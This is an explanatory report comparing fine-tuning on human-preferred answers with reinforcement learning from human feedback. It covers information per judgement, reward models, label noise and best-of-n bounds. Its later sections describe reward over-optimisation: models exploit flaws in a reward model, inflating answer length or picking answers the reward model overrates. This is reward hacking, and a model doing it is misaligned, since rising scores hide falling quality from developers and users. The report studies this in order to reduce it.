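# Fine-tuning on preferred answers versus reinforcement learning from human feedback: which makes better use of human judgements

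## Two ways to train a language model on human judgements

A language model is a program that takes a prompt and the text it has produced so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers to any prompt. The same prompt can therefore produce a good answer one time and a poor one the next. Training on human judgements raises the probability of answers that people like.

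In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. It then needs this kind of correction, because a likely continuation of a prompt is often a poor reply to it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gives the right name, but then continues with text about executive orders, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

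Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change this behaviour. Developers pair each prompt in a set with a target answer, then adjust the model's parameters to make each token of the target more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. SFT treats every target as correct and has no way to mark an answer as bad.

In this report, a judgement is one person's verdict on a model's answers, usually a rating or a pairwise choice. In a rating, a person scores a single answer, for instance from 1 to 7. In a pairwise choice, a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. A ranking of several answers can be split into many pairwise choices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used both forms in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models. Their contractors ranked between four and nine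 answers per prompt to supply training data, and rated single answers from 1 to 7 to evaluate the finished models. The judgements were noisy, with the contractors who produced the training data agreeing with one another 72.6% of the time.

Fine-tuning on preferred answers uses such judgements only to select SFT data. The model answers a set of prompts, people judge the answers, and developers run ordinary SFT on the ones that people chose or rated highly, discarding the rest. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford testbed for comparing methods of this sort, includes the simplest version, called Binary FeedME, in which the model produces two answers to each instruction, a judge picks one, and SFT continues on the chosen answer.

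Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the judgements to train a second model, called the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them without anyone having to read them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Early systems used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with a penalty for straying far from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then ran PPO on another 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

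According to Lambert, SFT updates the model token by token towards one specific text, while RLHF updates it based on the whole answer, using information about which answers are better than others, including which kinds to avoid.

### Where the target answers come from

Much of the confusion about these methods comes from the term "SFT" itself, which covers training on texts of very different origin.

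The targets may be demonstrations written by people. The InstructGPT project began by fine-tuning on contractors' answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. People write the whole text of a demonstration, so it can include things the model would never have produced by itself.

Developers can instead give the prompts to a stronger model and train the weaker one to imitate its answers, using them as the targets. This is called distillation. It requires no human judgements, and any gains in the weaker model come from the stronger one.

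The targets can also be answers that the model wrote and people chose. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, far less than a written demonstration, but it takes less effort, since recognising a good answer is usually easier than writing one. This is the only kind of SFT that competes with RLHF for the same data. Both need people to judge model answers, so the question is how each uses those judgements.

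In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against an SFT baseline. The baseline had learned only from demonstrations, whereas InstructGPT had also learned from rankings. Because InstructGPT had more human data, this well-known result does not show whether PPO was the best use of the rankings. The paper did not test SFT, also called behaviour cloning, on the rankings, but it listed "simpler behavior cloning methods that use a subset of the comparison data" among the alternatives worth exploring.

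Expert iteration is a hybrid of the two methods. In the version Dubois and colleagues implement, the language model writes many answers to each new instruction, a reward model picks the best, and the language model is then trained on the picks with SFT. The reward model can score answers that no person has read, but its errors affect which answers are used for training.

### FeedME and the text-davinci models

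OpenAI sold access to models of both kinds, and for much of 2022 outsiders confused them. That January, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the InstructGPT models as the new default on the company's API and named RLHF as their core technique. A footnote added that the deployed versions used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI would describe later.

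Few readers seem to have taken in the footnote. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, follows an earlier essay by the same author that blamed RLHF for odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, one of the deployed models. The author had discussed that behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them pointed out that OpenAI had not trained the model by RLHF. The author had to retitle the essay once the mistake came to light.

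The author withdrew the claim after hearing from several sources, before OpenAI had described the method it had used. OpenAI later described the "slightly different" method in its model index for researchers, a page of its documentation, and called it FeedME. According to a commenter under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the index defined FeedME as SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI used FeedME for text-davinci-002 and PPO against a reward model for its successor, text-davinci-003, which it released on 28 November 2022. Scale, which supplied OpenAI with the human feedback, gives the same account of both models in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*.

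Dubois and colleagues recall that the news led some people to question how much reinforcement learning mattered, since text-davinci-002 already worked very well without it.

The two models are a less clean comparison of the methods than this suggests. FeedME mixed demonstrations with picked answers, and OpenAI never published the proportions. Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project, said on the forum that the picked answers came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models. If some of those earlier models had been trained with RLHF, FeedME was partly distilling the output of the method it was being compared with. Text-davinci-003 may also have had both kinds of training. Microsoft's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, a support page that passes on OpenAI's documentation, lists text-davinci-002 as built on a code-completion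 model and text-davinci-003 as "an improvement on text-davinci-002". The measured differences between the two models therefore cannot isolate the effect of the method. Outsiders can no longer run new tests, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* set 4 January 2024 as the date for withdrawing both models.

### The argument of 2023

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) summarises the case against both methods to motivate a third, which trains on good and bad answers together. The February 2023 version said that SFT on picked answers was data-inefficient and difficult to generalise, and that RLHF suffered from an imperfect reward function and was very hard to tune. The final abstract keeps most of this and calls RLHF's optimisation "extremely challenging", but now says that methods relying on hand-picked answers are "challenging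 to apply in general", which could mean only that they suit few situations. The introduction supports the stronger reading, that these methods generalise poorly. It says that a model that sees only highly rated answers may fail to recognise and correct errors, and so may do worse on unseen data.

The argument contains four separate claims, and they need different kinds of evidence:

1. Picking answers wastes data, because the judgements on rejected answers go unused.
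2. A model trained only on picked answers generalises poorly to new prompts.
3. Reward models are imperfect stand-ins for the people whose judgements they learn.
4. Reinforcement learning is hard to optimise.

Picking preferred answers necessarily discards information, at least when the judgements are ratings. If people rate ten answers and only the one that scores 7 out of 7 is kept, ten judgements produce one training example. Whether the discarded information would have helped depends on what a learner could do with it.

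The claim about generalisation is empirical, and Liu and colleagues' explanation for it, the absence of bad examples, is one hypothesis among several. Lambert also holds that RLHF generalises far better across domains, but he compares it with instruction fine-tuning, a broader practice whose targets need not be answers that people picked from the model's own output. His comparison gives the claim some support but is not a direct test of it.

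Fine-tuning on preferred answers largely avoids the problem of imperfect rewards because it trains on answers that people actually picked, though their judgements are noisy. RLHF uses scores from a reward model, which predicts such judgements, and the language model can drift towards answers for which the predictions are wrong. But the reward model also lets RLHF learn from rejected answers and work on prompts that nobody has judged. The choice of whether to use a reward model therefore leads to either unused rejected answers or imperfect rewards, and much of the dispute is about whether the reward model adds more information than it distorts.

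Difficulty of optimisation is a separate issue. A team with enough computing and researchers' time can deal with it without collecting more human judgements. It still affects label efficiency indirectly, because a badly tuned run can waste the judgements used to train its reward model.

### Efficiency per judgement, prompt, sample and unit of computing

A method is efficient or inefficient only with respect to a particular resource. Label efficiency is the improvement a method obtains per human judgement. Efficiency can also mean improvement per prompt, per answer the model generates during training, or per unit of computing. The data split in Dubois and colleagues shows how much these measures can differ, even when two methods start from the same model and the same judgements.

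| Resource | Fine-tuning on preferred answers (Binary FeedME) | RLHF with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 10,000 pairwise choices | the same 10,000 |
| Prompts | 10,000 | 10,000 with judgements and 20,000 without |
| Generated answers | 20,000, two per prompt | the same 20,000, plus fresh answers throughout training |
| Computing | a further round of SFT | training a reward model, then generating, scoring and updating |

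If PPO produces the better model from this split, it makes better use of each judgement, because both methods use the same number. It may still do worse on every other row. An extreme case is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to a prompt and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. Dubois and colleagues set n at 1,024 by default. This method needs no judgements beyond those used to train the reward model and no further training of the language model, but at that setting the model must generate over a thousand answers for every reply.

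A ranking of four answers to one prompt contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, but the pairs overlap heavily. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset as if they were independent. Thirty-six pairs from one ranking give less information than 36 choices on separate prompts, and two studies that report the same number of comparisons may have used different amounts of human work.

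In the same paper, SFT of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, and its PPO stage took 60. One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations per second. The ratio of about twelve is only a rough guide, since the SFT run used demonstrations rather than preferred answers and the PPO run mixed in some pretraining data. Both figures are small next to the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3, the underlying model.

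Which resource matters most depends on who is training the model. Dubois and colleagues report that 1,000 judgements simulated by other language models cost $6, which they describe as 50 times cheaper than human annotation. That implies about $300 per 1,000 human judgements. A company that buys judgements by the hundred thousand therefore has reason to spend more on computing if doing so reduces the number it needs. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, trained on three existing public datasets, one of which has 19,578 comparisons. A group that does this gets its training judgements for free, and its remaining costs are computing and the labour of getting PPO to work.

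## What fine-tuning on preferred answers learns from a judgement

Fine-tuning on preferred answers involves sampling answers from a model, judging them, keeping the preferred ones and training on those. Dubois and colleagues sampled the pairs of answers for Binary FeedME from a 7-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 1.0, so the software drew each token with the probability the model gave it.

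Developers need a rule for which answers to keep. A strict threshold, such as FeedME's rating of 7 out of 7, may discard most samples. Keeping the winner of every pair yields one target per judgement, but the judge must read two answers each time.

The rule for choosing answers also affects which prompts stay in the training data. A strict threshold removes most of the prompts that the model handles badly, because its answers to them rarely get top ratings, and the model has the most to learn from these prompts. Keeping the winner of every pair retains all the prompts, but when both answers are bad, the model is still trained on the less bad one.

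### The loss and its gradient

Write x for a prompt, w for the answer that the judge picked and l for the one that lost. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

L = −log p(w | x)

where p(w | x) is the probability the model gives to w. That probability is a product over tokens, so the loss is a sum with one term for each token of w. To reduce it, training adjusts the model's parameters step by step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

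∇L = −∇ log p(w | x)

The rejected answer l appears in neither formula, so replacing it with any other rejected text would produce the same update. It affects training only because its rejection made w the target.

At each position in w, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient pushes up the score of w's token in proportion to one minus its probability, and pushes down every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. It therefore pushes down a token that would have led to l just as much as an equally probable token that would have led to something better than w.

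Leaving out the rejected answers keeps training stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes SFT on filtered answers as a reinforcement learning objective with the negative-reward examples removed. This objective has an upper bound, because the logarithm of a probability cannot exceed zero. Pushing an answer's probability down has no such limit, because the logarithm falls indefinitely as the probability approaches zero.

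With enough data, the loss is smallest when the model reproduces the distribution of kept answers. How much the model can learn therefore depends on how far that distribution differs from its own.

### How many bits a judgement carries

A pick from K answers has K possible outcomes, so it carries at most log2 K bits, which is one bit for a pair and two for a set of four. The 10,000 choices in Dubois and colleagues' data thus contain at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. The same limit applies to RLHF when it learns from the same choices.

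Richer judgements, such as rankings and ratings, contain more information, but picking answers to fine-tune on discards much of it. A full ranking of four answers has 24 possible outcomes and can carry up to 4.6 bits, of which the identity of the top answer accounts for at most 2. For a ranking of nine answers, the figures are 18.5 and 3.2 bits. A rating from 1 to 7 can carry up to 2.8 bits, but a threshold reduces it to a yes or a no. If one answer in ten passes, that yes or no carries 0.47 bits on average.

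These are all upper limits, and noisy judgements fall well short of them. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they were equally accurate and made independent errors, each picked the better answer about 84% of the time, and a choice between two answers then carries about 0.36 bits. This estimate is crude because some of the disagreement may have been about taste. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses judges who do not look closely, and concludes that what a learner can recover depends on the total attention behind the labels, so more labels do not help unless they add attention. A near-even split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that the judges missed the difference.

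A kept answer may be hundreds of tokens long, but its length does not add to this count because people contributed only the pick. In a demonstration, a person chose every token, and the model learns something new from each one it would not have predicted. A 200-token demonstration at two bits of surprise per token contains 400 bits, though many of them concern phrasing that does not matter. The tokens of a self-generated answer can surprise the model just as much, but that surprise comes from random sampling. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that, in reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, a sampled answer contains no useful signal without its reward, so a yes-or-no reward supplies at most one bit per sample. The same reasoning applies when the verdict comes from a person.

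When a model trains on its own samples, any average change in its parameters has to come from the selection. Without selection, the average of ∇ log p(y | x) over those samples is exactly zero, because it equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is always one. Individual samples still change the parameters, but the changes cancel on average. The calculation doesn't hold if the samples come from other models, as some did in FeedME. Their tokens then carry information from those models, not from the judges.

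Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of fine-tuning with few trainable parameters, gives the same contrast as a rule of thumb. Supervised learning provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while the usual kind of reinforcement learning provides a roughly constant number of bits per answer, regardless of its length. Fine-tuning on preferred answers uses the loss function of supervised learning but, like reinforcement learning, gets a roughly constant amount of information per answer.

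This mismatch makes the signal noisy. A judge may pick an answer because it gives the right date, but SFT also reinforces the answer's opening phrase. Such accidents cancel only over many pairs, where the phrase appears about as often among winners as among the model's samples in general. Morris and colleagues argue that SFT must therefore store irrelevant detail along with the useful part. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school maths problems while letting only 13 parameters change. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and SFT raised it to 83%. But the SFT targets were not the model's own samples, and they note that training on its own outputs might give different results.

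### A worked example with four answers

Suppose a model can give only four answers to a prompt, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. People value them at 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the mean reward is 1.00. Developers draw two answers at a time, a judge always picks the better one, and the model then learns to imitate the winners exactly.

A wins only if both draws are A, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The winner is A or B if both draws come from those two, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so B wins with probability 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33. The same subtraction gives 0.32 for C and 0.19 for D. The mean reward rises to 1.54. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the general formula for the best of n samples. An answer's probability of winning is the nth power of the probability that one sample is no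 better than it, minus the nth power of the probability that one sample is strictly worse.

A's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.16 even though the loss contains no penalty for it. A makes up 40% of the model's samples but only 16% of the targets, and the probabilities must sum to one. So a rejected answer can lose probability by being less common among the targets than among the samples. But this effect depends on many samples, whereas a penalty on l would act on a single pair.

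KL divergence measures how far the model has moved. It is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the first round moves the model by about 0.157 nats.

Further rounds repeat the whole procedure. The updated model writes new pairs, and people must judge those too.

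| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL divergence from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 1.54 | 0.157 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 2.08 | 0.587 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 2.51 | 1.124 |

B rises in the first round and then falls. At first it is compared mostly with A, and wins, but later it is compared mostly with C and D. A pairwise choice rewards an answer for being better than what the model currently writes, so the same answer can be a good target in one round and a poor one in the next.

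Two rounds of picking from pairs give the same distribution as one round of picking the best of four, and three rounds match the best of eight. Finding the best of four takes three pairwise comparisons per target. Working in rounds takes one, but the developers must retrain the model and collect a new set of targets each round.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse the same loop with a less reliable judge, who picks each answer with a probability proportional to e raised to its reward. With that judge, the first round of the example gives the answers probabilities of 0.25, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.17, and the mean reward reaches only 1.37. They also show that picking from K answers multiplies any answer's probability by less than K in each round. If the best answer starts at one in ten thousand,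 picking from pairs needs at least 14 rounds to make it a near certainty. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, although a single demonstration can show it to the model.

As this noisy judge picks from more answers at a time, a model that imitates its picks approaches the distribution that RLHF aims for at one particular penalty strength. With enough rounds of training, the mean reward approaches the highest value that the original model could reach, while the variety of answers shrinks until only those with the top reward remain. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets people's tastes shift as they see more of the model's output. Repeated training then amplifies any advantage an answer had at the start, so an answer may win because of its early lead. In both analyses, mixing in reference data at each round limits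 the drift. FeedME's demonstrations may have had the same effect.

### A limit on one round of picking

Exact imitation of the best of n answers cannot take the model far from where it started. Beirami and colleagues prove that its KL divergence from the original model is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

nats. Several earlier papers had given this formula as the exact value. It is nearly exact when n is small and every individual answer is improbable, as is normal for long texts. When a few answers dominate, it can be far too high. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) reaches the same bound by another route.

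The bound is 0.193 nats for pairs, 0.636 for the best of four and 1.204 for the best of eight, all slightly above the values in the four-answer example. Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats and doubles the number of answers the judge has to read. A reward model can pick from a thousand answers, which is too many for a person to read. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n beats a single sample from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. So a model that exactly imitates the winners from one round of pairs wins at most two thirds of comparisons against the original model, no matter how many pairs people judged.

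The bound also gives a rough estimate of how much evidence the losing answer provided. Suppose someone wants to test whether a judge follows a particular ranking of answers or just tosses a coin. If the judge follows the ranking, each pair with its winner marked is twice as probable as it would be under coin tossing, which is one bit of evidence. If only the winners are available, the average evidence per pair is the KL divergence between winners and ordinary samples, which is at most 0.193 nats, or 0.28 bits. By this measure, deleting the losers removes over 70% of the evidence. That supports Liu and colleagues' claim that picking uses data inefficiently, although keeping the losers helps only if the training method can use them.

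### Why rejected answers can also become more probable

The four-answer example assumes unlimited data and an exact fit, but real training has neither. Dubois and colleagues' data contain one pair of answers per instruction, so each instruction has only one winner. A model that fit the data exactly would always produce that winner, and in the example the winner would be A, the worst answer, 16% of the time. Real training has to stop short of an exact fit and rely on what the winners have in common across thousands of instructions.

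An exact fit also requires the model to raise the probability of one answer without raising that of similar ones. A neural network computes all its probabilities with the same parameters, so an update for w also changes l. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) measured this side effect in *ORPO*. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small pretrained model, on only the chosen answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains pairs of dialogues with the one that people preferred marked. They also tracked the log probability of the rejected answers, which rose along with that of the chosen ones. The rejected answers stayed about as probable as the chosen ones, and some became more probable.

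Hong and colleagues explain that SFT moves the model towards the general domain of the targets, in this case dialogue, and that the loss has no penalty for rejected answers. Two answers to the same prompt usually share a topic, a format and much of their wording, so most changes that make w more probable also make l more probable. In the four-answer example, A had to become less probable because the other three answers could gain probability only from A. A real model spreads its probability over a vast number of texts, most of them nothing like an assistant's reply, so w and l can both gain probability from those texts.

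Fine-tuning can improve a model even if it makes rejected answers more likely, since a mediocre reply may still be better than what the pretrained model would have written. But the model learns the preference only if the probability of the preferred answer, w, rises by a larger factor than that of the rejected answer, l. If both rise by the same factor, the model has learned to write dialogue but nothing from the judgement, and training on a randomly chosen answer from each pair would have worked as well.

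OPT-350M had a lot to learn about dialogue, and it trained on answers written by other models. A model that trains on its own samples already writes in the right style, and training doesn't, on average, change how likely it is to produce features that preferred and rejected answers share. The side effect should therefore be weaker for such a model, so the ORPO measurement is better evidence about SFT on other models' answers than about SFT on a model's own.

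## What a reward model learns from the same judgements

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper on getting more out of each label, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) start from a 9-billion-parameter model that has already gone through SFT. They replace the layer that produces next-token probabilities with a small new one that outputs a single number. The new layer starts with random weights, but the rest of the network keeps what it learned in pretraining. The model can therefore already recognise a wrong date or a rude reply, and only has to learn from the judgements how much people mind them.

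### Both answers enter the loss

Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. Reward models commonly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of a judge picking w over l depends only on the gap between their scores:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, w) − r(x, l))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss for one judgement is the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that the judge made, and its gradient follows by the chain rule:

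L = −log P

∇L = −(1 − P) (∇r(x, w) − ∇r(x, l))

A training step against this gradient raises the score of w and lowers the score of l with equal weight. Unlike in SFT, replacing l with another rejected text would change the update's direction and size, because P also depends on l.

The subtraction also removes much of what the two answers have in common. If the score is a weighted sum of features, any feature that w and l share to the same degree drops out. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, SFT on the chosen answers made the rejected answers more probable too, mostly because both were dialogue. Scoring dialogue highly doesn't reduce a reward model's loss when both answers are dialogue.

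The factor 1 − P sets the size of the step. If the model already gave the judge's choice a 95% probability, the factor is 0.05. If it gave that choice only 5%, the factor is 0.95, so the surprising judgement counts nineteen times as much as the expected one.

Scores also let the model predict preferences between answers that nobody has compared. Suppose people prefer B to A 73% of the time and C to B 73% of the time. Each preference corresponds to a score gap of 1, so C scores 2 higher than A and the model predicts that people will prefer C to A 88% of the time. The prediction can be wrong, since people may instead prefer A to C. In that case, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

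### Scoring answers that nobody has judged

Each judgement used to train the reward model affects how it scores every later answer from the language model, including answers to prompts that no judge has seen.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons drawn from 1,000 prompts, then used them to score 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. None of these answers, over a million in total, had appeared in a comparison. Picking the highest-scoring answers improved quality on the new prompts, and the improvement grew with the number of comparisons. A separate 70-billion-parameter reward model, rather than people, labelled the comparisons and measured the improvement.

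Scoring more answers with a reward model means that training can correct a language model's answers to new prompts. Fine-tuning on preferred answers also changes how the model behaves on new prompts, because it uses the same parameters everywhere, but nothing in that training corrects a bad answer to one of them. A reward model can give the bad answer a low score, provided that it detects the fault. The extra scores add no information about what people want, since that information comes only from the judgements and from pretraining.

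### Noise averages out, but shared bias doesn't

Judgements are an unreliable source for these scores. Dubois and colleagues asked several crowdworkers to judge the same pairs and found that one worker's choice matched the majority vote of three others only 66% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

As an illustration, suppose that every label is correct 66% of the time, whichever answer is better. The information in one label is then

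1 + 0.66 log2 0.66 + 0.34 log2 0.34 ≈ 0.075 bits

instead of the full bit in a perfectly reliable choice. At that rate, it takes about 13 labels to supply one bit. This is somewhat pessimistic, because the majority of three can also be wrong. If all four workers are equally accurate and make independent errors, 66% agreement implies that each is right about 74% of the time, and a label then carries about 0.17 bits.

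Both methods learn from the same labels, so the same noise affects both. When a judge picks the worse answer, SFT makes that answer more probable and the Bradley–Terry loss raises its score.

Random errors do not change which answer comes out ahead on average. If a fraction e of labels flips at random and people would really choose w with probability p, the recorded frequency is

e + (1 − 2e)p

which is above one half whenever p is. With 34% of labels flipped, a unanimous preference looks like a 66% one. The noise makes the preference look weaker but doesn't reverse it, and with enough labels it becomes clear. If 25 people independently judged the same pair at this accuracy, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. A reward model rarely gets 25 labels for one pair, but it can average over the many pairs in which, say, one answer is correct and the other isn't.

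Averaging doesn't remove errors that judges share. If judges favour longer answers regardless of quality, more labels give a more precise estimate of how much they favour length, and the reward model adds that amount to the score of every long answer. A majority vote wouldn't remove the bias either, since most of the judges have it.

This is a problem in AlpacaFarm, where the crowdworkers and the simulated judges preferred longer answers. The model's answers averaged 278 characters before preference training. Picking the best of 16 by reward-model score raised the average to 570, and PPO raised it to 637. Some of the extra text was probably useful, since a list of causes of stress gained explanations. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that reward models often learn to score longer answers higher, and that many evaluations now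 correct for this.

Fine-tuning on preferred answers has the same bias toward longer answers, because the answers judges prefer are longer than the ones they reject. But a reward model selects from far more answers, so it can make the bias much stronger.

### Over-optimisation

Even with unbiased labels, a language model can drift towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. This is called over-optimisation, and it means the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls.

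Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked the true reward.

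The true reward first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The researchers fitted one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R is the gain in true reward, α describes how quickly it rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both constants depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls back to zero at e times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

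Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the language model could move further before quality fell.

One question in the paper, about what is full of holes but still holds water, shows how a reward model fails. A small reward model picked "A sponge" from 10 answers. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado. It scored that answer almost four times as high as "A sponge", but the answer's true reward was below average. Results vary a lot between individual questions, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many of them.

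Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. When the score rises by one point, the true reward rises on average by

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the variances are equal, half of each apparent gain is real. The true gain is smaller than the score suggests but never negative. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every training comparison, the model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

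More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data barely helped. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The threshold comes from GPT-3-series models and might differ for others, but it suggests that a team with only a few hundred judgements can't assume a reward model will make good use of them.

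Since the labels in this experiment had no random errors, over-optimisation can occur without label noise. Dubois and colleagues' results suggest that noise makes it worse. They optimised models against reward models trained on three kinds of labels:

| Source of labels | Average disagreement with a majority of three | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated judges, with 25% of labels flipped at random | 0.43 | Yes |
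| One GPT-4 judge with a single prompt | 0.10 | No |

The single GPT-4 judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (65% against 66%), but its labels were much more consistent, which probably made them easier for a reward model to learn. Dubois and colleagues also found over-optimisation when they randomly flipped labels without varying the judges, although it was strongest when they did both.

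GPT-4 supplied the training labels and also evaluated the finished models, so the rising win rates could partly reflect models learning preferences peculiar to GPT-4. Consistent labels still helped when people did the evaluating. A model trained by PPO on labels from the single GPT-4 judge won 50% of human comparisons against text-davinci-003, while one trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43%. PPO on human labels did better than either, so consistent simulated labels were still less useful than labels from the people whose preferences the model was meant to satisfy.

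### What later work has changed

Since 2022, researchers have focused on how much they can reduce over-optimisation by using more judgements or newer ones. None of the work from 2025 and 2026 described here eliminates it.

Gao and colleagues had already suggested training in rounds. After each round, people judge the model's latest answers and developers train a new reward model. If a total distance d is split into k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same, adding up the gains gives

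R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Running k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the true reward, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds on AlpacaFarm's instructions, again using a large reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation decreased over the rounds, but most versions gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the newest labels. Old judgements apparently remain useful even after the language model has changed. The models being trained were very small by current standards. The language model had 410 million parameters and the reward models had at most 160 million.

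Aouad and colleagues asked how the best achievable true reward depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe with a clean formula. Their theory treats answers as random draws from a bell curve of quality with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If a fraction p of them suits a given prompt, a learner can at best find the best of about 2pM answers, and the best of m draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of log m. The KL divergence K from the original model sets a similar limit, so the gain is at most

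σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

By this formula, letting the model diverge further than the comparisons support brings no benefit. Each time the number of comparisons doubles, they support at most about 0.7 nats more divergence.

Experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons fitted the square-root-of-log curve closely. On that curve, achieving the same improvement again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm, which fitted the smallest reward model's results almost as well, implies 150 million. On either curve, later judgements add far less than earlier ones. The pattern held slightly less closely when random errors flipped 33.6% of the labels, which is close to the disagreement among AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers. But no people supplied labels, and the researchers only selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a language model.

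Some newer reward models write a verdict in text, sometimes with reasons, instead of producing a score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies these models and notes that earlier evaluations had distinguished a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons from the quality of the language model trained with it. A reward model can do well on ordinary answers and still fail on the unusual ones that optimisation finds. A common response is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. The 2025 survey recommends this as a practical way to reduce over-optimisation.

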